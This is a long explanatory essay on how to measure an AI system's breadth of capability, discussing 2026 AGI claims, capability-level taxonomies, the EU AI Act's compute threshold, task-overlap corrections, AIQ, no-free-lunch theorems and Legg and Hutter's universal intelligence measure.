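# Measuring how broadly capable an AI system is without the labels "narrow" and "general"

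## What the question asks and what a concrete measure needs

AI researchers call a system "narrow" when it does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or transcribing speech, and "general" when it does many different kinds. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) became popular around the turn of the century. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to projects like Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Neither label quantifies breadth. Researchers have since proposed measuring it by counting tasks, grading problems by difficulty, looking for statistical patterns in test scores, or timing how long the same work takes a person. Whether any of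 these methods captures breadth depends on what we require of a measure.

In September 2026 two prominent people in the industry declared that AGI existed, and nobody could check the claim. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". His post, reprinted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, contained a count of chips but no criterion for AGI. In March he had described AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but the September post did not include that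 criterion, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed both statements a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concluded that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

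At a press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the company had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it had not happened that way.

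OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To measure a system against this definition, someone has to list the kinds of economically valuable work, decide whether "most" means most occupations, most hours or most wages, and choose which humans to compare the system with. Each choice can change the result even if the system stays the same.

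### General compared with what?

One problem is that people call a system "general" without saying what they are comparing it with. Sometimes the comparison is with another AI system. Early language models were general compared with Deep Blue, since they could summarise a letter as well as discuss a chess opening, but they look rather limited compared with a 2026 model that operates a desktop computer. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who was working in AI research when the term spread, told Scientific American that it served as "a pejorative" for everybody else's work. People can use the term that way without defining where generality begins.

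More often the comparison is with people, and it matters which people. One widely cited definition requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Roytburg illustrates that standard with a list of ten tasks by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, which includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, something very few well-educated adults could do. The human reference point also changes over time. The psychologist Gary Lupyan observes in Scientific American that schoolchildren who pass calculus today do something that was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but that this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors. In Musser's article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, a researcher who promoted the idea of AGI early on, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

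The third comparison is with a list of tasks, which the other two implicitly rely on. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A later proposal, the "coffee test", required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with physical objects, and, in Mitchell's account, common definitions of AGI then shrank to cognitive tasks, and eventually to what a person can do at a computer connected to the internet. Disembodied systems therefore came closer to counting as "general" because people had shortened the list.

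When these comparisons are left open, informed people can look at the same machines and reach opposite conclusions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because people could then make an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, doesn't consider current systems general because they need to read so much before they can do anything. The two men probably agree on most of what the models can and cannot do, but Agüera y Arcas counts the tasks a system can attempt, while Bach considers how much a system must read to learn them.

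### From a task to a score

A *task* is a kind of problem together with a rule for scoring success, and an *item* is a single problem of that kind. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. It succeeded if the rule requires only that the playlists end up in Spotify, but failed if the rule also requires that they get there without supervision.

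*Performance* is the share of items that a system gets right on a particular test. It depends on the test as much as on the system. Suppose a system is tested on multiplying two whole numbers of equal length, and it answers 98% of three-digit items correctly, 50% of six-digit items and 4% of nine-digit items. Its performance is 74% on a test made up half of three-digit and half of six-digit items. If nine-digit items replace the three-digit ones, the same system's performance is 27%.

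The two tests differ in the *difficulty* of their items, a number for how hard each item is. In this example, the number of digits can serve as the difficulty, and anyone can count the digits before any system takes the test. The system's *ability* is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, which is six digits on either test. This figure doesn't show whether the system can write a sonnet, so every measure also needs a *task range*, the set of tasks it is meant to cover.

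Once the range covers more than one task, the results need a *weighting*, which fixes how much each task counts towards the final score. Astra's published results show how much the weighting can change that score. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (expert-level academic questions). The average is 71.3% if the four count equally. It rises to 80.1% if mathematics gets half the weight and the other three split the rest evenly, and falls to 66.6% if the academic questions get half instead. Adding a fifth test from the same list, AutomationBench, where OpenAI reports 41.4%, lowers the equally weighted average to 65.3%. None of these averages is the correct one. Equal weighting is still a weighting, and an accidental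 one, since it depends on which tests people happened to build.

The system being measured must also stay fixed. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% when the testers changed the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The AGI Society raises a related worry about a proposed proof that OpenAI disclosed within days of the AGI claims. OpenAI says a more capable internal model generated the proof and Astra only formalised and verified it. A company's combined achievements can look very broad even if none of its individual systems is.

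### Why more levels do not make a unit

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to organize the labels. It sorts systems into a grid with two columns, narrow and general, and six rows for levels of performance: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A Competent system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th. The paper classifies the chess engine Stockfish as Superhuman and narrow. It classifies ChatGPT as Emerging and general, which means "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

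The grid keeps breadth separate from level, which is important. As Musser points out, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. But Morris and her colleagues graded level in six steps and breadth in only two. Scientific American notes that the paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human level for comparison. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks remained "an active area of research". Until someone finds them, nobody can tell whether a system that handles forty tasks and one that handles four thousand belong in the same column.

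*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as one of four properties of an AI agent, alongside autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of its goals. It replaces the labels "narrow" and "general" with a scale of five levels, from a system confined to a single specialised task to one that covers the full range of human cognitive tasks. The scale describes systems better than the two labels because it leaves room for the many systems in between. It still doesn't give a quantity, and adding more levels wouldn't change that.

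In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished between kinds of scale. Some scales only give ranks, so we may replace the numbers with any others that keep the same order. On a scale with equal steps, such as degrees Celsius, the gap from 10 to 20 is also the same as the gap from 20 to 30. We may then only replace each value *x* with *ax + b*, where *a* is positive, as we do when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The zero on such a scale is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A scale with a true zero, like length or working time, allows only a change of unit, *ax*, so "twice as much" has a meaning.

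The DeepMind levels are ranks, and averaging ranks goes wrong quickly. Take two systems and two tasks. System A is Competent at one task and Virtuoso at the other, and system B is Expert at both. Three ways of turning the levels into numbers all respect the definitions:

| How one numbers the levels | Competent | Expert | Virtuoso | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the scale | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
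| Percentile of skilled adults | 50 | 90 | 99 | 74.5 | 90 |
| One skilled adult in how many does as well | 2 | 10 | 100 | 51 | 10 |

The systems tie in the first row, B wins in the second and A wins in the third. The levels give no reason to weight one row more than another, so this scale can't show which system is better overall. The generality levels of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the same weakness. No fact would settle whether the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and a scale with fifty levels would have forty-nine steps with the same problem.

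Equal steps in difficulty are hard to define even when the numbers are exact. In the multiplication example, going from three digits to six and then to nine adds three digits each time. But the method taught in school needs *n*² single-digit products for two *n*-digit numbers, which makes 9, 36 and 81 products, so by that count the second step is much larger than the first (45 against 27). Both counts are correct, but they give different scales of difficulty, and preferring one requires a further reason, such as that it better predicts where systems fail.

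### A legal definition without a measure

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A company that places such a model on the European market must, among other things, prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The definition leaves "generality" unexplained and does not specify how many tasks make a wide range or what makes two tasks distinct.

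In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a working substitute. As a first indication, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The compute threshold is meant to match a recital of the Act that mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads). By that rule, a billion-parameter model would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and a ten-billion-parameter model after about 1.7 trillion.

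A compute threshold is practical to administer, because a developer knows its compute before release and an outsider can estimate it. But compute only measures how much arithmetic went into a model, and a developer can use any amount of it to train a single skill. The Commission accounts for this in its guidelines, which discuss models trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, that still fall outside the definition. A chess-playing model is excluded because of its type of output. A model that only transcribes speech generates text and so meets both conditions, but the Commission makes an exception and excludes it because its set of tasks is narrow. To apply that exception, an official has to judge generality without a measure. The abilities that correspond to the threshold will also change, since better training methods produce the same abilities with less compute.

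Other rules and contracts have used similar words. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to AGI. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had that role, according to the report that Siegler quotes. Mitchell warns in Scientific American that where public policies refer to AGI, a change of definition could change how they apply. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks it "simply impossible" to write one regulation that fits all the definitions.

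### Four tests for a measure

What would do better than the labels? A concrete measure of breadth should pass four tests.

1. Its task range is stated.
2. Its number has a meaningful unit.
3. The number for one system does not move when other systems are added to the comparison.
4. The number predicts success on tasks outside the test.

*Levels of AGI* lacks an adequate task range and an adequate unit. The EU's compute threshold has an excellent unit with a true zero, and a system's figure doesn't change when others build new systems. But the threshold has no task range, and compute predicts breadth so loosely that the threshold needs exceptions.

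According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage proposed ten substantially different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Anyone can read the list, and a system's count doesn't depend on how its rivals perform. The unit of measurement is weaker, because every task counts equally. Mastering a new video game within hours is worth as much as writing a screenplay, and the meaning of going from six to seven depends on which task is added. The threshold of eight is a judgement by two people who know the field. It may be a good one, but no one has shown that a system with eight successes does better on a task outside the list than a system with five.

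Many published scores fail the third test. Suppose a league table divides every score by the best score so far. A system with 40 points gets 0.80 when the best score is 50. If a new system then scores 80, the first system drops to 0.50, although its abilities haven't changed. Such a measure is *population-relative*. It can be useful for choosing a product, but we can't use it to tell whether systems are getting broader over time. Human percentiles are a borderline case, because adding another AI system doesn't change them but recruiting a different group of people does.

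Most of the disagreement is about whether results on some tasks predict results on others. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so an employer can use a good exam result to predict how someone will do at work the exam didn't cover. Psychologists have often attributed this to a single underlying factor, called *g*, though Lupyan and many others dispute that interpretation. We need separate evidence to make the same inference about machines. Mitchell objects to giving AI systems the bar exam or the SAT because a machine with a high score can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could, and because such tests don't distinguish flexible learning from repeated training data. Comparison with people may also lead us to underestimate how closely a model's abilities are linked. A person with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics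 or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas argues to Musser that language models have no clean separation between language and these other abilities, so progress in language improves the others too. If he is right, we might learn a lot about a model's breadth from a fairly short test. The only way to find out is to score systems on some tasks, predict their results on others, and count the wrong predictions.

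## Which tasks count, and when two tasks are really one

The simplest way to measure breadth is to count the tasks a system can do, but the count depends on how we divide them up. A pocket calculator that adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 does one task if addition is a single task. It does a thousand if "add 7 to a number" and "add 8 to a number" are different tasks, and a million if every pair of numbers is a separate task. The definition of a task allows all three counts because it doesn't specify how broad a kind of problem may be.

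How a designer divides tasks also changes average scores. Suppose a model gets 90% of translation items right and 30% of programming items. On a test with one translation task and one programming task, its average is 60%. If the designer splits translation into nine language pairs, and the model gets 90% on each, the average rises to 84%. The increase comes entirely from translation now having nine-tenths of the weight, not from any improvement in the model.

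### How many separate tasks a test contains

A pollster has a similar problem when she interviews 100 people from a handful of families. Relatives tend to agree, so she learns less than she would from 100 strangers. Survey statisticians correct for this using the *correlation* between answers, a number that is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no tendency to do so.

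We can borrow the correction for AI tests. Suppose many systems take *n* tasks, and we rescale the scores so that each task has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 across the systems. If the average correlation between two tasks is *r*, the systems' overall averages have a variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* unrelated tasks the variance would be 1/*m*, which shrinks quickly as *m* grows because each system's strengths and weaknesses cancel out. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated tasks that would spread the systems equally far apart:

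*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 tasks with an average correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding tasks of the same sort barely helps, since *m* can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Average correlation | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*m* describes the equally weighted average of the tasks, so it can differ from the true number of tasks. For example, a test with 99 copies of one task and a single unrelated task contains two distinct tasks. The average correlation is 0.98, so the formula gives 1.02. The unrelated task hardly counts in the equally weighted average, and we can't learn from *m* that we should have given it more weight.

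A more serious problem is that *r*, and therefore the effective number of tasks, depends on which systems we test. Say four language models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on translation and exactly the same on programming. The correlation is 1, so the two tasks count as one. Now add a translation engine that scores 60 on translation and 0 on programming, and a programming tool that scores 0 on translation and 60 on programming. The correlation drops to 0.17 and the effective number of tasks rises to 1.7, although the tasks haven't changed.

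### Measuring overlap with a pool of small networks

One way to reduce this dependence is to choose a pool of systems in advance and use it only for measuring tasks. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) does this with small neural networks. It places each task at a point in space, with related tasks in similar directions from the centre and more complex tasks farther out. A system's score, its AIQ, is the volume it fills in this space.

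To measure a task's complexity, they train many randomly constructed networks of different sizes on it and sort them by score into thirty bands. They keep the smallest network in each band. The complexity is the area under the curve that these networks trace:

*C* = ∫ *S*(*v*) d*v*

Here *S*(*v*) is the size of the smallest network that reaches score *v*, and *v* usually runs from 0 to 1. If a network needs 1,000 parameters for any score up to 0.5 and 9,000 for any higher score, the complexity is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 9,000 = 5,000.

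To measure how dissimilar two tasks are, Pereyda and Holder mix them in varying proportions, retrain a network on each mixture and plot its scores. They draw a straight line between the network's scores on the two pure tasks and take the area between that line and the plotted scores as the dissimilarity, on the assumption that tasks with little in common interfere with each other. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has a dissimilarity of 0.00017 from itself. Its dissimilarity from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, is 0.018, which they take to mean that the two are closely related. That may not follow, because a network with spare capacity could learn two unrelated tasks without losing accuracy on either, and the measure would then rate them as similar.

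The dissimilarities between all pairs of tasks determine the tasks' directions from the centre, and each task's complexity determines its distance. To score a system, Pereyda and Holder multiply each task's distance by the system's performance on it, between 0 and 1. The score is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the resulting points and the centre.

With two unrelated tasks, the volume is the area of a triangle. Suppose the tasks have complexities 4 and 3, and a system scores 100% on the first and 50% on the second. The triangle then has sides of 4 and 1.5 at a right angle, so its area is 3. If we add an exact copy of the first task, the system's plain average rises from 75% to 83%, but the area stays at 3, as it should in a measure that resists double counting. However, multiplying the sides penalizes a single failure harshly. A system that is perfect at nine unrelated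 tasks and scores zero on a tenth has zero volume, so it gets the same AIQ as a system that can do only one of them, such as a calculator.

The experiments mostly check whether these measures behave sensibly on tasks that people already understand. When Pereyda and Holder appended copies of the MNIST images to the collection, its complexity stayed constant, while its entropy, a standard measure of information content, grew with every copy. They also built a test suite from six tasks: MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, CIFAR10, its 100-category version, and balancing a pole on a moving cart in two and in three dimensions. MNIST and the clothing pictures came out as similar, and so did the two pole tasks. The six tasks covered only about two dimensions of the task space. In a separate suite of 16 variations on the three-dimensional pole task, four or five dimensions accounted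 for most of the space.

The evidence that AIQ ranks systems better than an average does is weaker. Pereyda and Holder removed artificial neurons from networks to weaken them, and in very small networks AIQ followed the loss of neurons more evenly than the average score did. But in larger single-layer networks, AIQ fell as they added neurons, which is hard to explain if AIQ measures capability. They also scored four pole-balancing systems from other institutions and their own baseline on three of the variations. The baseline had the lowest average but ranked higher on AIQ. Nobody tested the five systems on further tasks to see which ranking better predicted their performance.

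The framework comes closer than a league table to keeping one system's score fixed when others are added, because the map stays the same until the pool changes. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge this dependence on the pool, and they haven't applied the method to language models. Comparing every pair among *n* tasks takes about *n*² measurements, and even these small experiments used roughly 950,000 hours of computing.

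### Why all possible problems cannot count equally

Even with a perfect map of which tasks overlap, we would still have to decide how much each part of it counts. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods perform equally well on average if we make the seemingly neutral choice of including every possible problem and weighting them all equally.

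They considered methods that search for the best point of an unknown function, one point at a time. Their proof relies on several assumptions. The function has finitely many points and finitely many possible values. Looking at the same point again doesn't count as a new look. A method's score depends only on the values it finds, so running time plays no part. And every function from points to values has equal weight. Under these conditions, any two methods *a* and *b* satisfy

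Σ P(*d* | *f*, *k*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *k*, *b*)

where the sum runs over all functions *f*, and *d* is a list of values that the method might find in its first *k* looks. Because this holds for every list, it holds for any score that we compute from the list. That includes a pass mark, so counting the problems a method solves doesn't get around the theorem. Random search does as well as anything else.

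Two boxes are enough to see why. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, which makes four possible problems, and a method may open one box:

| Left box | Right box | Method that opens the left box | Method that opens the right box |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | 0 | 0 |
| empty | prize | 0 | 1 |
| prize | empty | 1 | 0 |
| prize | prize | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

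Experience wouldn't help here either. If the left box holds a prize, two problems remain possible, and the right box holds a prize in only one of them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the corresponding result for machine learning, which Wolpert published in 1996. Every learner gets 50% of the unseen examples right, averaged over all possible ways of sorting examples into two classes.

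Unequal weights can break the tie. If "prize on the left only" comes up half the time and the other three problems a sixth of the time each, opening the left box succeeds in two-thirds of cases and opening the right box in one-third. A measure of breadth therefore has to weight problems unequally to separate systems at all. Leaving a problem out gives it a weight of zero. But unequal weights aren't always enough. If each box independently holds a prize nine times out of ten, both methods succeed 90% of the time. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure in the problems favours a method only when the method matches it.

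### The dispute over whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many problems we can't imagine (Fast Company, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, 2025). He gave chess as an example of a human limit, saying people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to search through enough moves.

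Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reprints the exchange. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. He considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He believes brains and large AI models come close to this. On chess, he found it more telling that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game.

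In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author argue that people define generality by what humans do, and so find humans to be general. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess compared with other people but bad at it compared with an ordinary computer program. The four also argue that no system can be good at everything computable. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no single method is best at everything, and if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. A system could meet a definition that covers only human tasks, or only paid work, but in their view such a definition no longer deserves the word "general". They would rather judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks.

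They reply to Hassabis that even if brains could compute anything with unlimited time and memory, real brains handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, and "we can't perceive our blind spots".

The energy argument works for the range it names but doesn't carry over easily to smaller ranges, because it assumes that every task needs its own share of the budget. The calculator doesn't fit that assumption, since it handles all million sums with one circuit. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can do harm when the tasks compete. How broad a finite system can be therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap.

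Goldblum and colleagues give reasons to think that real tasks overlap a lot. They measure structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Random data almost never have a short program. The chance that a random string can be compressed by 20 bits or more is below two in a million, so a uniform average over all problems is an average over problems with almost nothing to learn. Real datasets have much more structure, and Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many of them well below their original size.

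They also checked Wolpert and Macready's condition that the learners match this structure. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, even though the "images" had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and untrained language models both favoured number sequences with simple rules.

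These results are a good answer to the claim that the theorem rules out broad systems in practice, but they don't show that one broad system can match the best specialist on every task. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict protein structures, and doubt that a system that must also fold laundry could predict them as well. The theorem can't settle that question, so it has to be tested by experiment.

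Neither side's meaning of "general" is much use for measurement. In Hassabis's sense, a laptop that slowly tries every possible program would count as general if it had unlimited time and memory. LeCun's sense covers all possible problems, and every real system can handle almost none of those, so that sense doesn't distinguish a calculator from a language model. A measure needs a smaller, specified range of tasks and a rule for weighting them, such as by simplicity or economic value. Goldfeder and colleagues may be right that such a range doesn't deserve to be called general, but a system's score over it is just as informative.

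Combining scores requires weights, but some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights are. Suppose system A scores 80 and 70 on two tasks, and system B scores 60 and 50. A comes out ahead under any weighting. The weights matter when each system does better on at least one task. If a third task gives A 40 and B 90, A leads overall only if that task gets less than about 29% of the weight, so B wins if the three tasks count equally. Anyone who publishes such a comparison can report the 29% along with the scores, so that readers can decide for themselves how much the third task matters.

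## Weighting every computable task by its simplicity

We can choose a rule for weighting tasks before anyone lists the tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed such a rule for every task a computer could set, giving less weight to tasks that need longer descriptions. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wanted a number that would apply equally to people, animals and programs.

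### The formula, term by term

The *agent* is whatever takes the test, such as a program, a rat or a person pressing buttons. The *environment* is everything the agent has to deal with, such as a maze or an opponent at chess. On each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a goal can't be explained to a rat in words. An environment together with its rewards is a task, since the rewards determine how success is scored.

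One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. With fair coins, guessing "one head" wins half the rounds, and guessing "none" or "two" wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will detect the bias and change its guess.

The first quantity in the formula is the *value* *V*(π, μ), the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 over 80 rounds of exploration and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a cut-off, so they allow each environment to give rewards at any time and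 require only that its total reward never exceeds 1.

The task range is all *computable* environments, those where a program could calculate the probability of every next observation and reward. This includes games of chance. Legg and Hutter argue that, as far as anyone knows, it also includes the physical world, because no established law of physics is uncomputable.

The weights come from Kolmogorov complexity, applied here to environments instead of datasets, so *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Every additional bit halves the weight:

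Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's *universal intelligence*. Legg and Hutter measure a program's length in a language where no program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. Equal weights can't be spread over infinitely many environments, and even over a finite collection, the no-free-lunch theorem makes them useless for telling systems apart.

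Legg and Hutter weight simple environments heavily so that agents that prefer the simplest explanation that fits their observations do well on average. This preference is known as Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter regard it as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

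*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simple explanations may be the best choice for predicting the world, but it doesn't follow that tasks with short descriptions matter more. The coin game, for example, takes far fewer bits to describe than diagnosing a patient does, but it isn't more important.

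### What the weights do to breadth

Three environments with *K* = 3, 5 and 10 bits have weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the other two, so it scores 0.125. Agent B earns the full reward only in the other two and scores about 0.032, roughly a quarter of A's score for succeeding at twice as many tasks. An agent would need perfect results in 128 ten-bit environments to match one perfect result in a three-bit environment.

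The measure still penalises some kinds of narrowness. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. Nine times out of ten the program picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue collects a large reward in the chess environment, which has a small weight, and almost nothing anywhere else. The learning program can exploit simple regularities in many environments, so it scores higher. Its score rises further if its table covers the last two rounds instead of one, and rises again if it also plans two rounds ahead.

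So breadth counts, but mostly across environments with very short programs. These aren't always the easy ones. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so any agent succeeds there, but its weight is tiny. They also suspect that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

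AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(−*K*), and takes the action with the greatest expected reward over the whole future. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute *K*.

### An ideal that nobody can compute

To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to run every shorter program and check its output. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can determine which. Searching therefore gives only an upper limit on *K*. If we find a 40-bit program for an environment, *K* is at most 40. But if an undiscovered 12-bit program also produces that environment, its weight should be about 270 million times larger than 40 bits would imply.

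*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) counts this as a major limitation and suggests the Speed Prior, a weighting that also penalises long running times. Legg and Hutter had mentioned the same solution, but they defend the uncomputable version as a definition, by analogy with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, and nobody can check for every kind. If we instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of statistical tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to keep the clean definition and look for better tests.

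That is a good reason to distinguish a test from what it tests, but a measure also has to rank actual systems. The three environments in the example have a total weight of 0.157, and all environments together may have a weight of as much as 1. A leads B by 0.093 on these three, but up to 0.843 of the weight lies in untested environments. A finite test guarantees the order of two agents only if the lead is larger than the untested weight.

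### The choice of programming language

*K* also depends on the language we write the programs in, because an operation that is a short built-in command in one language may take many lines in another. The technical term for the programming language is the *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.

The difference is limited because a translator that lets the second language run programs from the first adds at most its own length to any program. This result, the *invariance theorem*, makes the choice of language unimportant for very long strings. The choice matters more here because program length is in the exponent, so a few extra bits can change a weight a lot. A 100-bit translator allows weights to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

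In the three-environment example, seven bits are enough. Suppose that a second language needs ten bits for the first environment and only three for the third:

| | Bits in language 1 | Weight | Bits in language 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 3 | 0.125 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Second environment | 5 | 0.031 | 5 | 0.031 |
| Third environment | 10 | 0.001 | 3 | 0.125 |
| **Score of A** | | **0.125** | | **0.001** |
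| **Score of B** | | **0.032** | | **0.156** |

A was ahead by a factor of four and is now behind by a factor of 160. Neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as one chose among simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved how severe the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They allow any weighting that gives every computable environment a positive weight and keeps the total at or below 1. They use a slightly larger class of environments than the 2007 paper and give less weight to later rewards, but scores still lie between 0 and 1.

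Their first result about the measure concerns AIXI, which is supposed to be the best possible agent. For an AIXI built with any permitted weighting, and for any small number ε, there is another permitted weighting under which that AIXI scores at most ε, although the best possible score is at least 1 − ε. The proof uses an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent starts with the action this AIXI takes first, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. The new weighting gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε and shares the remaining ε among all environments in their old proportions.

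The second result, in the opposite direction, is that every computable agent scores within ε of the maximum under some permitted weighting. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes an agent that does nothing. To favour a given agent, they put half the weight on an environment that behaves like the original mixture of environments for as long as the agent being scored acts exactly as the favoured agent would. After the first departure, the environment gives no further reward. Under such weights, AIXI would imitate the favoured agent unless it expected very little reward from doing so.

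If only a fixed number of rounds counts, some languages even make all agents tie. Leike and Hutter design a language in which every program begins with a string of bits, one for each round, that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaged over all such strings, the rewards don't depend on the agent's actions.

They also prove that no agent beats another under every weighting. If one agent did at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, the two would have to act differently at some point. But some computable environment leads them to that point and then rewards only the second agent's choice, so the first agent does worse there. One system can lead under any weights when there are three tasks, but never when all computable tasks are included, so every ranking depends on the weights.

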